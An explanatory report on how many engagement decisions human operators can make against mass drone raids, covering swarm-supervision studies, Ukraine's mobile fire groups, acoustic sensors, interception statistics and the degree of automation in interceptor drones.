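The report also proposes an index of how difficult a raid is at any moment. It multiplies the total number of tracks by the number of hostile tracks, their average speed, the number of unknown tracks and their average speed. Doubling the number of aircraft in every category would make the index eight times as high. The formula was an assumption about how an operator's load grows, and the project produced no scores to test it against.

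One of the proposed performance scores has a different problem, which is that it gives little credit for sound decisions made slowly. For each target, it compares the time the operator left the target unengaged with the time it was available, plus an allowance of 1.5 seconds. An operator who engages after 20 seconds earns about 7% of the credit for that target, and one who never engages it earns nothing.

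Later in the 1980s, Army researchers used a testbed called the Realistic Air Defense Engagement System to draw up standards for short-range air defense crews. *Short Range Air Defense (SHORAD) Engagement Performance Criteria* describes the standards as preliminary and outlines further tests to adjust them for the difficulty of each scenario.

In a more recent study of attention, *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*, Fox, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) asked participants to follow two, four or six hostile targets on a radar display, in some conditions among hundreds of friendly tracks. Some participants also had to spot brief radar interference. The experiment imitated the work of operators of Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for warships. It measured how efficiently people followed targets and noticed interference, both of which come before a decision to fire.

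### One commander and a hundred robots

Research on friendly drones and robots has produced much larger numbers. Its basic measure is fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

The interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with one robot. The activity time runs from when the operator turns to the robot until it stops doing useful work. If a drone takes 30 seconds to instruct and has an activity time of five minutes, one operator can keep ten drones working before the first needs attention again.

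Fan-out depends on the task and the equipment, so there is no single human limit. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested six professional drone pilots on simulated building inspections, using a headset that showed the fleet above a miniature 3D model of the site. The pilots could supervise five to ten drones and still keep track of the situation. With larger fleets of up to 15, they tended to wait for alerts and react to problems.

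The best-known demonstration with a larger group took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was part of a program by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop swarms for fighting in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* On the main days of data collection, one commander supervised 81 to 93 real drones and ground robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

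The commander wore a virtual reality headset and started parts of a prepared plan or gave orders, such as to survey a building, rather than steering the robots. Software could then choose suitable robots, which planned their own routes and avoided obstacles. Other people changed batteries and watched for safety problems. Two commanders took turns. Both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours every week.

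During the trial, software estimated the commander's overall workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. A value of 60 or more counted as overload. The estimates often crossed that threshold, but only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable ones were above it, or about 32 minutes out of nearly 17 hours. Julie Adams told Oregon State University that the overloads lasted "just for a few minutes at a time" and that the commanders still completed their missions.

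The 3.2% workload figure is less certain than it looks because the researchers could not measure visual workload. Their eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so they used an average from a model of a different task. That part of the estimate could not rise if a crowded display strained the commander's eyes. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the team replaced the bad readings with random values based on the good ones. The completed missions are better evidence that the arrangement worked than the workload figure is.

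Another team in the same program divided the work differently. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles, including an operator, an engineer responsible for the health of the swarm, and a commander who set the mission but did not directly command the robots. One person can supervise a hundred robots under the right conditions, but that may not be the best way to staff the job.

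An operator's workload may depend on sudden changes in the number of drones as well as on the total. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone disappeared, and participants had to report its color and rate their mental workload from one to seven. When the number of drones changed by only two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy followed no clear pattern. After a small decrease, participants tended to rate their workload higher than when the number had not changed, possibly because some of the earlier strain remained.

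Larger changes had a different effect. Participants were less accurate after the number of drones rose by eight or twelve than when they had just watched the same number, and more accurate after it fell by as much. A salvo is a sudden increase, so the result suggests operators might do worse just as one arrives. But the participants were members of the public with a few minutes of training, and spotting a missing dot is very different from approving an interception.

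### Why hostile tracks are different

Fan-out resembles the part of the capacity formula that divides the engagement window by the decision time. But engineers can lengthen the activity time by giving a robot more autonomy, while the attacker's speed and route largely determine the engagement window. Delay also has different consequences, because a friendly drone that has finished its task can wait or fly home, as many did at Fort Campbell, while a hostile drone that the operator hasn't reached keeps flying towards its target.

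The commander at Fort Campbell also controlled much of the pace, because a mission plan had several phases and the commander could start the next one when ready. An air defense officer can't delay the second salvo until the first is dealt with.

A friendly robot also provides much of the information its operator needs. The robots at Fort Campbell transmitted their position, battery level and current task whenever they had a connection. Even the mock hostiles were easy to identify, because DARPA had marked them with printed tags that the robots could look up in a table. In air defense, identifying a track can be the slowest part of the decision.

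One person can direct many robots mainly by commanding them as a group. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, found that workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the operator commands the group instead of each member. A commander can send out forty robots with one order because he or she already knows that all forty are friendly. Approving fire at forty tracks as a group saves time in a similar way, but only after a person or a machine has established that each track is hostile. Studies of swarm control that start with known robots leave out this identification work.

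No public study appears to have measured how quickly and accurately a trained operator decides whether to fire at each drone in a mass raid when decoys and civilian aircraft are on the same screen. Nor does any appear to have compared per-target approval, group approval and supervised automatic engagement against the same raid, counting both the weapons that got through and the friendly aircraft hit. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* proposes timing how long operators take to acknowledge and to verify a target, because evaluations of these systems tend to focus on the sensors.

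The missing figure could change whether a person can approve each interception in a particular defense. At the Navy players' pace of about eight seconds per decision, the invented battery's officer could judge 13 drones flying at 500 km/h, more than the firing channels can engage. If each decision took a minute, the officer could judge only one.

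## How does Ukraine defend against raids of hundreds of drones?

Ukraine has faced more mass drone raids than any other country. In September and October 2022, its forces shot down about 220 Shaheds, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* (2026). In October 2026 alone, they stopped 7,143 attack drones and decoys, 2,688 of them jet-powered, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

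Ukraine relies heavily on mobile fire groups, small crews with machine guns, light cannon or shoulder-fired missiles on a vehicle. Commanders send them to a drone's expected path. Reporters from the Kyiv Independent spent a night in late March with one crew in Sumy region, on the Russian border. Russia launched 60 drones and dozens of missiles at Ukraine that night. Within minutes of meeting the reporters, the crew's leader had detailed intelligence about a group of Shaheds.

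### From engine noise to a track

Such a warning may come from Sky Fortress, a national network of acoustic sensors. It began when two Ukrainian engineers working in a garage put a microphone and a mobile phone on a six-foot pole to listen for drones. The network had about 9,500 sensors by July 2024, when US General James Hecker described it to the press, and about 14,000 by January 2026, according to *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026) from JALLC, NATO's center for lessons learned. Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024) reports that a central computer combines the data and sends each drone's route to the fire groups' tablets. A smaller network, Zvook, covers about 5% of the country.

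A propeller-driven Shahed hums like a lawnmower, and software picks that sound out of the background noise. Locating the drone takes several microphones. Sound travels at about 340 meters a second, so if one microphone picks up the engine three seconds before another, the drone is about a kilometer closer to the first. Readings from more microphones narrow down the position, and a series of positions gives the drone's speed and direction.

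A position calculated from sound is always slightly out of date. Sound takes about 15 seconds to travel five kilometers. In that time, a drone flying at 185 km/h moves about 750 meters, and a jet at 500 km/h moves two kilometers. Software can correct for this while the drone flies straight, but it can't detect a turn until 15 seconds later.

Each sensor costs $400 to $1,000, so all the sensors in the network cost between $5.6 million and $14 million. A single PAC-3 missile for the Patriot system costs $5 million, according to UNITED24 Media. If the sensors were evenly spaced across the country, they would be about 6.5 kilometers apart.

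Microphones also detect drones flying too low for distant radars to pick up. Because the earth curves, a radar on a ten-meter mast cannot detect a drone flying at 100 meters until it is about 54 kilometers away, however powerful the radar is. Ukraine's Swedish-built Giraffe radars reach up to 100 kilometers against higher targets, and its smaller RADA radars track targets at 10 to 35 kilometers. In November 2026 the Air Force first showed a Swedish Saab 340 radar plane, which from a height of 6,000 meters can track aircraft and missiles 300 to 400 kilometers away. Allies also share data from their own aircraft, but UNITED24 Media describes the radar coverage as far from complete.

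UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress* reports that the fire groups receive the sound data already merged with radar data. Reading the result takes little skill. Militarnyi's *US General discussed the work of the Ukrainian acoustic drone detection system* quotes Hecker as saying Ukraine teaches a soldier to use the tablet in six hours.

Hecker's main evidence for the network was a single raid of 84 drones. The sensors tracked all of them, and the fire groups shot down 80, or 95%. The general chose this raid because it went well, and it took place before Russia sent jet drones in large numbers. But the raid was substantial, and the fire groups shot down nearly all the drones with machine guns after a few hours' training on a tablet.

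### Which weapon gets which drone

Ukraine divides the targets roughly by difficulty. The Air Force's missile troops take ballistic and cruise missiles, and everyone else concentrates on drones, according to LB.ua's *Чому без системного підходу МВГ не наздоженуть Шахеди* (2026), an article on the weaknesses of the fire groups. This division often breaks down during a raid, and commanders then reassign targets to whatever can reach them.

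Cost is one reason for the division. The Kyiv Independent compares a $50,000 drone with IRIS-T and NASAMS missiles, which cost about $1 million each.

The cheaper defenses include interceptor drones, which Ukraine began to use at scale in 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they flew almost 55% more combat sorties in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types by May. Fighters and army aircraft also chase drones. In late November, *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) listed six ways Ukrainian forces had brought down jets within 13 days. The newest were a laser and a ground robot, though a presidential adviser thought it too early to discuss mass production of the laser.

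Jamming doesn't require anyone to assign a jammer to each drone. In autumn 2026 Ukraine installed antennas and equipment at hundreds of sites around Kyiv to cut the radio links that operators in Russia use to steer some Shaheds. *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and forced the Russians to pause and modify their drones. One decision to switch on such a system affects every drone that depends on the link, but not drones following a preset route without it.

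The shared picture does not give one commander control of every weapon. In November 2026 the defense ministry was still working to join its air defense weapons in a single battle-management system, according to *Підвищити ефективність збиття ворожих снарядів* (2026) in the government newspaper Урядовий кур’єр. The minister was also discussing with air defense crews how to link different missile systems in one tactical network. So a crew can see a drone on its tablet while the battery best placed to hit it is under another chain of command.

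### Who gives permission to fire

A fire group's gunners have at least two levels of command above them. In ТСН's *“Небо” проти “Шахедів”* (2026), a special forces commander with the call sign Nebo ("Sky") explains that he takes orders from a duty officer and coordinates a crew of a driver and three machine gunners. The group has up to five approved positions in its sector and may move three to five kilometers from each. The crew uses software, sight and hearing to judge whether a drone is still heading for the sector. If it is, they may drive towards it to gain time to prepare.

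A group in Poltava region works in much the same way. Its three members, a leader, a gunner and a driver, move out when a control post tells them to, according to 24 Канал's *Приходится постоянно адаптироваться к новым российским БПЛА* (2026). ArmyInform's *They hunt in the dark* (2025) describes another three-person team. One soldier sits underground with a tablet that shows every detected target, a second stands by the machine gun, ready to aim and fire, and the third rests. They change places every two hours.

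These orders set each crew's position and the part of the sky it covers, but it is less clear whether the crew must also ask before each shot. The approved positions and sectors look like advance authorization, which would fit the change in 2022, when officers stopped waiting for permission from headquarters. Ukraine has published little about who authorizes fire from missile batteries and fighter jets, where a mistake could do far more harm than one with a machine gun.

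If crews do decide for themselves whether to fire, they don't have to wait for headquarters to approve each shot. Headquarters could still be slow to send a crew to the right place, and that delay would look like a shortage of crews.

Identification is also easier over Ukraine than over most countries. Civilian airliners stopped flying there in February 2022, so an unidentified aircraft heard at night is unlikely to be an airliner. Defenders could still mistake friendly aircraft for targets, since Ukrainian fighters and interceptor drones fly in the same airspace, and Ukraine has lost an F-16 during a mass raid.

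Even with permission, the crew needs to find the drone and have it in range. Nebo told ТСН that rain, fog and low cloud are the worst conditions. When a drone flies above the cloud, his crew can hear it but not see it. The crews use thermal sights at night, but these don't work through thick cloud either. Crews also have to consider what is below the drone, because nobody can reliably predict where it will fall if damaged.

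Firing at a drone can endanger the crew. Crews that shoot at the light Gerbera drones Russia sends over Ukraine reveal their positions, according to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian mobile firing groups hunt for Russian Shaheds*. In April 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, then an adviser to the defense minister, reported that steered Shaheds were attacking fire groups while the groups were busy with other drones. UNITED24 Media's *Russian forces use guided Shaheds to hunt Ukrainian mobile fire groups* quotes him as saying the tactic had already caused casualties. A crew may therefore have a good reason to let a Gerbera pass. That choice has become harder, because Gerberas that used to carry only a small charge now have warheads of about 25 kilograms, according to 24 Канал.

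### How many drones get through

The largest wave of propeller drones in 2026 came between May 11 and 17, when Russia launched 2,500 of them, according to Harasym and colleagues. Ukraine shot down a high share, and Russian launches then declined noticeably.

Jet drones reversed that trend. Russia launched about 350 of them in June, 1,500 in July and 2,730 in September. Harasym and colleagues found that the gap between launches and interceptions began to widen in June. They blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to see the change coming.

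In September Ukraine intercepted about 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones. In October it intercepted 66% of them, compared with 89% of ordinary Shaheds, according to General Staff figures in the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). In the week of November 22 to 28, it shot down 871 of 1,126 jet-powered drones, or 77%, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). On December 6 the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80% and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us", according to Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026).

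The interception rate rose quickly, but so did the number of launches. The table shows both per day. Nobody published the number of jets launched in October, but 2,688 shot down at a rate of 66% implies about 4,070 launches.

| Period in 2026 | Jets launched per day | Share shot down | Jets not shot down per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 91 | 55% | 41 |
| October | about 131 | 66% | about 45 |
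| November 22–28 | 161 | 77% | 36 |

The share of jets that Ukraine missed fell from 45% in September to 23% in late November, but the number it missed each day fell only from 41 to 36. The UN counted 95% more civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025, though its count includes people killed by other weapons.

All of these rates come from Ukrainian officials. Some count only drones shot down, while others also count drones that jammers sent off course. Drapatyi's figure of 95 to 100% for ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather, is higher than the General Staff's 89% for October. A drone that wasn't shot down may have crashed in a field, so the share that gets past the defenses can be larger than the share that hits a target.

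High interception rates on single days also make the news. Air defenses shot down or jammed 84% of the jet drones in a daytime raid on September 30, a record according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). The next day the rate was 83%, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's air defense intercepts over 83% of Russian jet drones* (2026). But the rate for all of October was only 66%. In late October the General Staff put the rate for one jet model, the Geran-4, at nearly 60%, with 80% in some attacks, according to Murdoch's *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (2026).

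### What a jet does to a fire group

Faster drones can cut a fire group's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Speed alone does not explain the whole drop. A jet drone at 600 km/h is a little more than three times as fast as a Shahed at 185 km/h, so it should cut a minute to about 18 seconds.

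Height and position can account for the rest. The crew in ArmyInform's account uses a Browning machine gun with an effective range of about two kilometers. If a drone flies straight and level past such a gun, the time it spends in range is:

time in range = 2 × √(range² − height² − sideways distance²) ÷ speed

The sideways distance is how far to one side of the gun the drone passes. The table shows the results for some possible paths.

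| Drone's path | 185 km/h | 500 km/h | 600 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead at 800 m | 71 s | 26 s | 22 s |
| Overhead at 1,500 m | 51 s | 19 s | 16 s |
| At 1,500 m, 1 km to one side | 34 s | 12 s | 10 s |
| Overhead at 1,900 m | 24 s | 9 s | 7 s |
| At 2,000 m or higher | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |

The first Shahed that Nebo's group shot down was flying at 800 meters and 140 km/h, so it would have stayed in range of such a gun for up to 94 seconds. A jet near the top of the gun's reach stays in range for about seven seconds, and the crew needs part of that time to turn and aim the gun.

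Even a slow drone can fly too high for a gun to hit. Gwara Media gives the range of the ZU-23, a Soviet twin-barreled cannon, as 2,500 meters, while Shaheds fly at 1,500 to 2,800 meters and sometimes at 3,000. A drone that stays at 2,800 meters is out of range for its whole flight, whatever the crew decides. Even with an electronic tracking system, one ZU-23 gunner hopes for one hit per hundred shots.

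Early warning makes human approval much easier to keep, because the crew can decide whether to shoot before the jet enters range for its seven seconds. If a jet flying at 500 km/h appears on the tablet 50 kilometers away, the crew have six minutes' notice. They can use that time to settle whether the track is hostile and whether they may shoot, and keep the last seconds for aiming. If they first learn of the jet when they hear it, they have to do all of this in the same few seconds.

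A fighter avoids some of these limits because it can chase a drone instead of waiting for it to pass. According to Drapatyi, F-16s account for 40% of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine shoots down. If the same share held in October, F-16s would have shot down about 1,075 that month, or 35 a day.

### Why the drones got through

Ukraine does not publish the timing data that would show which drones and missiles got through because no one decided in time to intercept them. Its totals and its officers' complaints still allow some comparisons.

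Drapatyi complained to reporters that Ukraine has problems with the supply of air-to-air missiles for its F-16s and MiGs, which are among its main weapons against the jets. Faster approval would not help a pilot who has run out of missiles, who may still have a cannon but needs to get much closer to use it.

Jet drones get past Ukraine's defenses more often than slower drones, probably because of their speed. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counted about 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones that got through in the last full week of November. Jets were nearly 60% of the drones launched but 78% of those that got through. Under the same commanders, Ukraine stopped 91% of the slower drones that week. Human approval may still be part of the problem, because a faster drone leaves less time to approve a shot as well as to take it. But people were able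 to handle most of the more than 1,900 drones launched that week.

Over the autumn, the number of jets per day rose by about three-quarters, and the share shot down rose too. If waiting for approvals were the main problem, larger raids should have produced worse results. The record on September 30 is stronger evidence because it concerns a single raid. Ukraine stopped 146 jets, or 84%, which implies that about 174 attacked, nearly twice the daily average for that month. Commanders may have sped up approvals during these months without announcing it, and daily totals don't show how closely the drones bunched together. Still, the officials who explained the improvement talked about aircraft and interceptors.

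Some of the worst results came against small numbers of drones. During the mass attacks of May 13 and 14, the defense around Kyiv did well, but 11 of the 12 Shaheds in one western district reached their targets, LB.ua reports. Twelve propeller drones are unlikely to overwhelm the people deciding whether to fire. The Air Force was discussing the poor results of some of its fire groups at the time, and LB.ua notes that no country can reliably cover all of its territory. A crew that was in the wrong place, had the wrong weapon or had too little training would explain the result better than a delay in getting permission to fire.

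Warning is harder to assess. Radar coverage is incomplete and low cloud can hide drones flying above it, so some crews presumably get their targets late or never find them. Restrictions on US satellite services in October exposed how much Ukraine relies on them, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026). If a fire group loses its link, its tablet stops updating and it can't receive any order that has to come from headquarters. An investigator might then attribute a drone that gets through to either a failure of warning or a failure to decide.

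The clearest Ukrainian case of drones and missiles escaping because no one made a decision in time is still the spring of 2022, when crews waited for calls that never came. If today's fire groups had to ask headquarters before every shot, that problem could return, because one radio call might take longer than a jet-powered drone spends within range of the gun. A crew with advance permission can still judge each drone for itself if it is warned before the drone arrives.

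## What do interceptor drones still leave to the operator?

Once a drone comes into range, a machine gun crew has seconds to shoot at it. An interceptor drone takes minutes to reach its target, and a pilot is busy flying it the whole way. Most of the automation Ukraine has tested so far takes over parts of that flight, while a person still chooses the target.

### A hand-flown interception

An interceptor crew has three or four members, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026). The pilot flies the drone, and the navigator tracks the target and helps the pilot find it. A technician prepares the drone, and an engineer fits the warhead. The crew works in a fixed zone with one radar, which shows where the attacking drone and the interceptor are. Situation centers combine data from dozens of these radars and decide which defenses to use.

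The crew can launch a multicopter, a drone with several rotors that takes off vertically, within a minute of putting it on the pad. Some teams wait for confirmation before they arm the warhead, as Euromaidan Press saw at a training session in 2025. The pilot then climbs towards the target. From several kilometers away the drone's camera shows little but sky, so the navigator gives the pilot directions to the Shahed. Once it appears on the video feed, the pilot usually chases it from behind and sets off the charge beside its nose, where the Shahed carries its warhead. An explosion there destroys the Shahed in the air, while a Shahed that only veers off course may explode on the ground.

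The length of the chase depends on the difference in speed:

time to catch up = gap ÷ (interceptor's speed − target's speed)

The Sting, one of Ukraine's best-known interceptors, reaches 315 km/h, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s 5th Assault Brigade Trades $2,000 Sting Drones For $50,000 Russian Shaheds* (2026). Behind a Shahed flying at 185 km/h, it closes a one-kilometer gap in 28 seconds. If the Shahed flies at 250 km/h, closing the same gap takes the Sting 55 seconds and almost five kilometers of flight. It can't catch a jet flying at 370 km/h from behind.

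Wild Hornets, the Ukrainian group that makes the Sting, says its crews hit more than 300 Russian drones in 36 hours on May 13 and 14, 2026, and that one crew hit 120 of them, an average of one every 18 minutes. If three or four people were on duty at a time, each kill took about one person-hour. Most crews are presumably slower. A miss also takes time, because the pilot has to fly the drone back with its charge still armed so that someone can disarm it by hand.

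Few people can fly this well. Bower and Martire (2026), in *Interceptor Training and Employment*, describe a Ukrainian course on another interceptor, the P1-SUN, that they took as US soldiers. The students had two attempts at an obstacle course, with no warm-up. Nearly half failed, although most had just finished three weeks of training on a different drone. In a DroneXL (2025) report, the head of a Ukrainian charity's interceptor program said that hit rates in combat started at about 30%, depending on the pilot and the conditions.

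One advantage of flying interceptors by hand is that the pilot sees the target on video before destroying it and can still catch a mistake the crew made from the radar picture. This second look takes little extra time, because the pilot has to watch the target anyway.

### How terminal homing works

SkyFall, which makes the P1-SUN, demonstrated a version with terminal homing in June 2026. The pilot flew the interceptor towards a replica Shahed until its shape was clear on the screen, ordered the software to follow it, and let go of the controls. The pilot's last action was to press a button for the strike, according to DroneXL (2026), which drew on a New York Times report.

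Software of this kind repeats four operations many times a second:

1. A daylight or thermal camera takes a picture.
2. A detector, a program that has learned from earlier footage, marks anything that looks like a target.
3. A tracker links the marks from one picture to the next and predicts where the target will appear, so that one blurred picture doesn't lose it.
4. A guidance law turns the target's position into steering commands.

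SkyFall used more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions to train its detector. The P1-SUN Long, a longer-range version, can spot a target up to 800 meters away, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). At that distance, the image gives the detector little detail. If a camera has 640 pixels across a 30-degree view, a Shahed's 2.5-meter wingspan covers about four pixels at 800 meters and 15 at 200 meters.

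Many missiles use a guidance law with the name proportional navigation:

turn rate = N × rate at which the direction to the target changes

If the direction to the target stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two aircraft will collide. The interceptor therefore turns N times as fast as that direction drifts, where N is a constant, usually between three and five. If the direction drifts by two degrees a second and N is four, the interceptor turns at eight degrees a second, which reduces the drift and steers it towards the point where the target will be. An interceptor that always pointed straight at the target would end up chasing it from behind.

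Because the software runs on the drone, it can finish the attack after a jammer or a hill has cut the radio link. It also removes the pilot's steering errors in the last seconds, and those errors matter most against jet-powered drones. Ukraine's defense ministry announced on December 8, 2026 that a homing interceptor had hit a Geran-5 head-on, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026). An interceptor that meets a jet from the front doesn't have to be faster than the jet, but it has very little time to aim. If the interceptor flies at 300 km/h and the jet at 600, they close at 250 meters a second and cover the last 800 meters in just over three seconds. If the video lagged by a tenth of a second, the jet would be 25 meters closer than it looked to the pilot. A pilot can't reliably steer during those three seconds, but someone can approve the target beforehand.

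Homing doesn't help until the target is in view. A sergeant in a Ukrainian anti-drone platoon, call sign Pegasus, thinks getting the interceptor that close is the harder part, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026). Cloud and fog still block the camera. DroneXL (2026) reports that Russia has also programmed Shaheds to make random turns every few minutes to throw off the targeting software, and has fitted some with rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind thermal cameras.

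If an interceptor drone carries on after losing its radio link, the operator can no longer call it off. Its maker could program it to abort when the link fails, but then any jammer that cut the link would also stop the interception.

### Six interceptors compared

The table lists the systems roughly from least to most automated. Most of the speeds come from a list that Butterworth-Hayes compiled for the news site Unmanned Airspace. Interceptors on Brave1's online marketplace usually cost between $1,140 and $2,275.

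| Interceptor | Top speed | Price | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | 315–343 km/h | about $2,000 | Flies it to the target and triggers the charge |
| Zerov-8 | 326 km/h | — | Flies it while software marks and tracks the target |
| P1-SUN with homing | up to 450 km/h | about $1,000 without extras | Flies it until the target is in view, then orders the attack |
| Octopus 100 | over 300 km/h | — | Brings it near the target, after which it homes by image recognition |
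| Merops | over 280 km/h | well above the Sting | Brings it within sight of the target, after which it attacks by itself |
| MaXon | 300 km/h | about $3,500 | Selects a target on a radar display and orders the attack |

The word "autonomous" is a poor guide to what an interceptor leaves to the operator. Butterworth-Hayes lists the Zerov-8 as an autonomous interceptor, but its developer says the tracking software doesn't interfere with the flight and that the pilot chooses the direction of approach.

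Merops, from a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has the highest published hit rate of the six, at 95%. DroneXL (2026) gives this as the rate after a pilot has guided the drone into visual range. If it excludes flights that never found a target, the share of launches that end in a kill would be lower.

### The Kharkiv test and its 95%

MaXon Systems, a Kyiv startup, took less than a year to develop the 95% automated interceptor that Fedorov announced on June 8, 2026. Ukrainian forces had already used it in combat in the Kharkiv region. According to *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the 95% refers to the cycle from launching the interceptor to destroying a Shahed.

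The operator presses one button to launch the interceptor, which climbs to a set height and waits there. The operator then selects a Shahed on a display of radar data and presses "Start". An autopilot flies the interceptor to the target using radio beacons and onboard sensors, because jamming often makes satellite navigation unusable. Near the target, homing software from a Dutch company takes over.

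Neither the ministry nor the company has explained how it arrived at 95%. The figure could be a share of time. If an interception took five minutes and the operator spent 15 seconds choosing the target, the other 95% of the time would be automated. A share of steps would be much lower, because selecting the target and ordering the attack are at least two steps out of fewer than ten. Defence Blog instead reports "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with pilots making minor corrections, so pilots were still on hand during the test. That percentage could describe the share of flights or the share of each flight.

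None of these readings shows how many targets an operator can approve, because automating the flight doesn't shorten the decision.

Launching an interceptor before choosing its target gives the crew more time to decide. The interceptor can cruise for up to 70 minutes, so the crew can launch it on an early warning and approve the target later, when the track is clearer and the interceptor has already climbed.

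On the other hand, the operator approves a symbol on a radar display before the software compares the target's appearance with what it has learned. Unless someone watches the video, no one takes the second look that a pilot would. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* reports that the operator can cancel the attack at any moment. To notice a mistake in time, though, the operator would need to see the camera picture and have a working radio link.

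The interceptor's combat record was still small in June. MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, spoke of several confirmed kills. The interceptor is too slow to chase jets at 300 km/h, and the company was planning a faster version.

### One operator and several interceptors

SkyFall's interceptors still needed one pilot per mission in June. Brave1 wants one person to manage several interceptors. Companies are working on drones that coordinate with one another and on central control of several drones, which is closer to use in combat, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*. Solntsev wants one operator to run several launch sites from tens or hundreds of kilometers away, much as a Patriot command center directs several launchers. SkyFall is testing a system that launches interceptors automatically when radar detects an attack.

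A pilot who spends five minutes on each interception can attempt 12 an hour. An operator who only chooses targets can choose 180 an hour if each choice takes 20 seconds, as it did for the officer in the invented battery. If each interception still takes five minutes, choosing targets would become the slowest step only with more than about 15 interceptors in the air at once.

Radio congestion may limit the number of interception attempts before the operator does. Bower and Martire found that only six to eight drones can work in one area before their video signals crowd the radio band. If each attempt takes five minutes, eight interceptors can make 96 attempts an hour, about half as many as the operator could approve. Drones that fly themselves and send less video might ease that limit.

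Drones in a salvo arrive closer together than an hourly average suggests, but slow ones still leave the operator some time. MaXon's interceptor has a working radius of 30 kilometers, which a Shahed flying at 185 km/h takes nearly ten minutes to cross. An operator could choose 29 targets in that time, though the interceptors would have too little time to reach the last few.

Brave1's statements about the operator's role are hard to reconcile. Kyiv Post reports that the organization aims for fully autonomous interception with people "in the loop for target control". In *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* (Altman, 2026), however, Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said that Ukraine sometimes keeps a human in the loop but "mostly" uses a human on the loop, who can arm, disarm or cancel, but the system doesn't have to wait for a decision.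 He said that Ukraine hits far more Shaheds this way.

Both accounts could be true if Hrytseniuk meant the part of the flight after the operator has chosen a target. The MaXon system would fit this, since it needs an order to attack and then lets the operator cancel the attack. But if he meant that some interceptors attack without an order, Ukraine already uses supervised automatic engagement. Hrytseniuk named no system and gave no hit rates for either arrangement.

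### Jamming, pilots or approval

Developers give three main reasons for automating interceptors: jamming cuts the link to the pilot, skilled pilots are scarce, and human decisions are too slow for mass attacks. Each problem requires a different kind of automation. Terminal homing deals with jamming near the target, and an autopilot for the whole flight reduces the need for pilots. Only a system that fires without an order removes the wait for approval.

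Ukraine has been shooting down thousands of Russian drones a month with people still choosing and chasing the targets. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said that Ukraine's "small air defence" had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to Protz (2026), in *Ukraine's commander-in-chief*. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Down 3,500+ Russian Drones in a Month* credits all of them to interceptor drones. But small air defense also includes army helicopters, whose crews shot down more than 500 drones in April, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026). The interceptors' total for May may therefore be nearer 3,000, or about 100 a day.

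Interceptor drones' share of Ukraine's interceptions has grown quickly. In March, FPRI's *Better Late Than Never, US and Allies Race toward Ukrainian Counter-Shahed Tech* put it at nearly a third of the aerial threats Ukraine stopped. By early June, Syrskyi was crediting them with most of the attack drones Ukraine brought down.

Artificial intelligence played a small part in this. SkyFall counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shaheds between November and June, out of thousands of interceptions by its drones, or a few percent at most. In nearly all the others, pilots flew the drone to the target themselves.

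The shortage of pilots has the best evidence behind it. Hrytseniuk said in May that Ukraine could build more than 2,000 interceptors a day. Russia launched an average of 242 long-range drones a night that month, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation. Factories could therefore supply about eight interceptors for each of these drones, if the military bought them all. SkyFall's head of autonomy told the New York Times that training enough skilled pilots was the bottleneck, and that Ukraine's existing pilots are on duty around the clock. An academy in Kyiv told DW that a pilot needs about a month to learn to control a drone at high speed.

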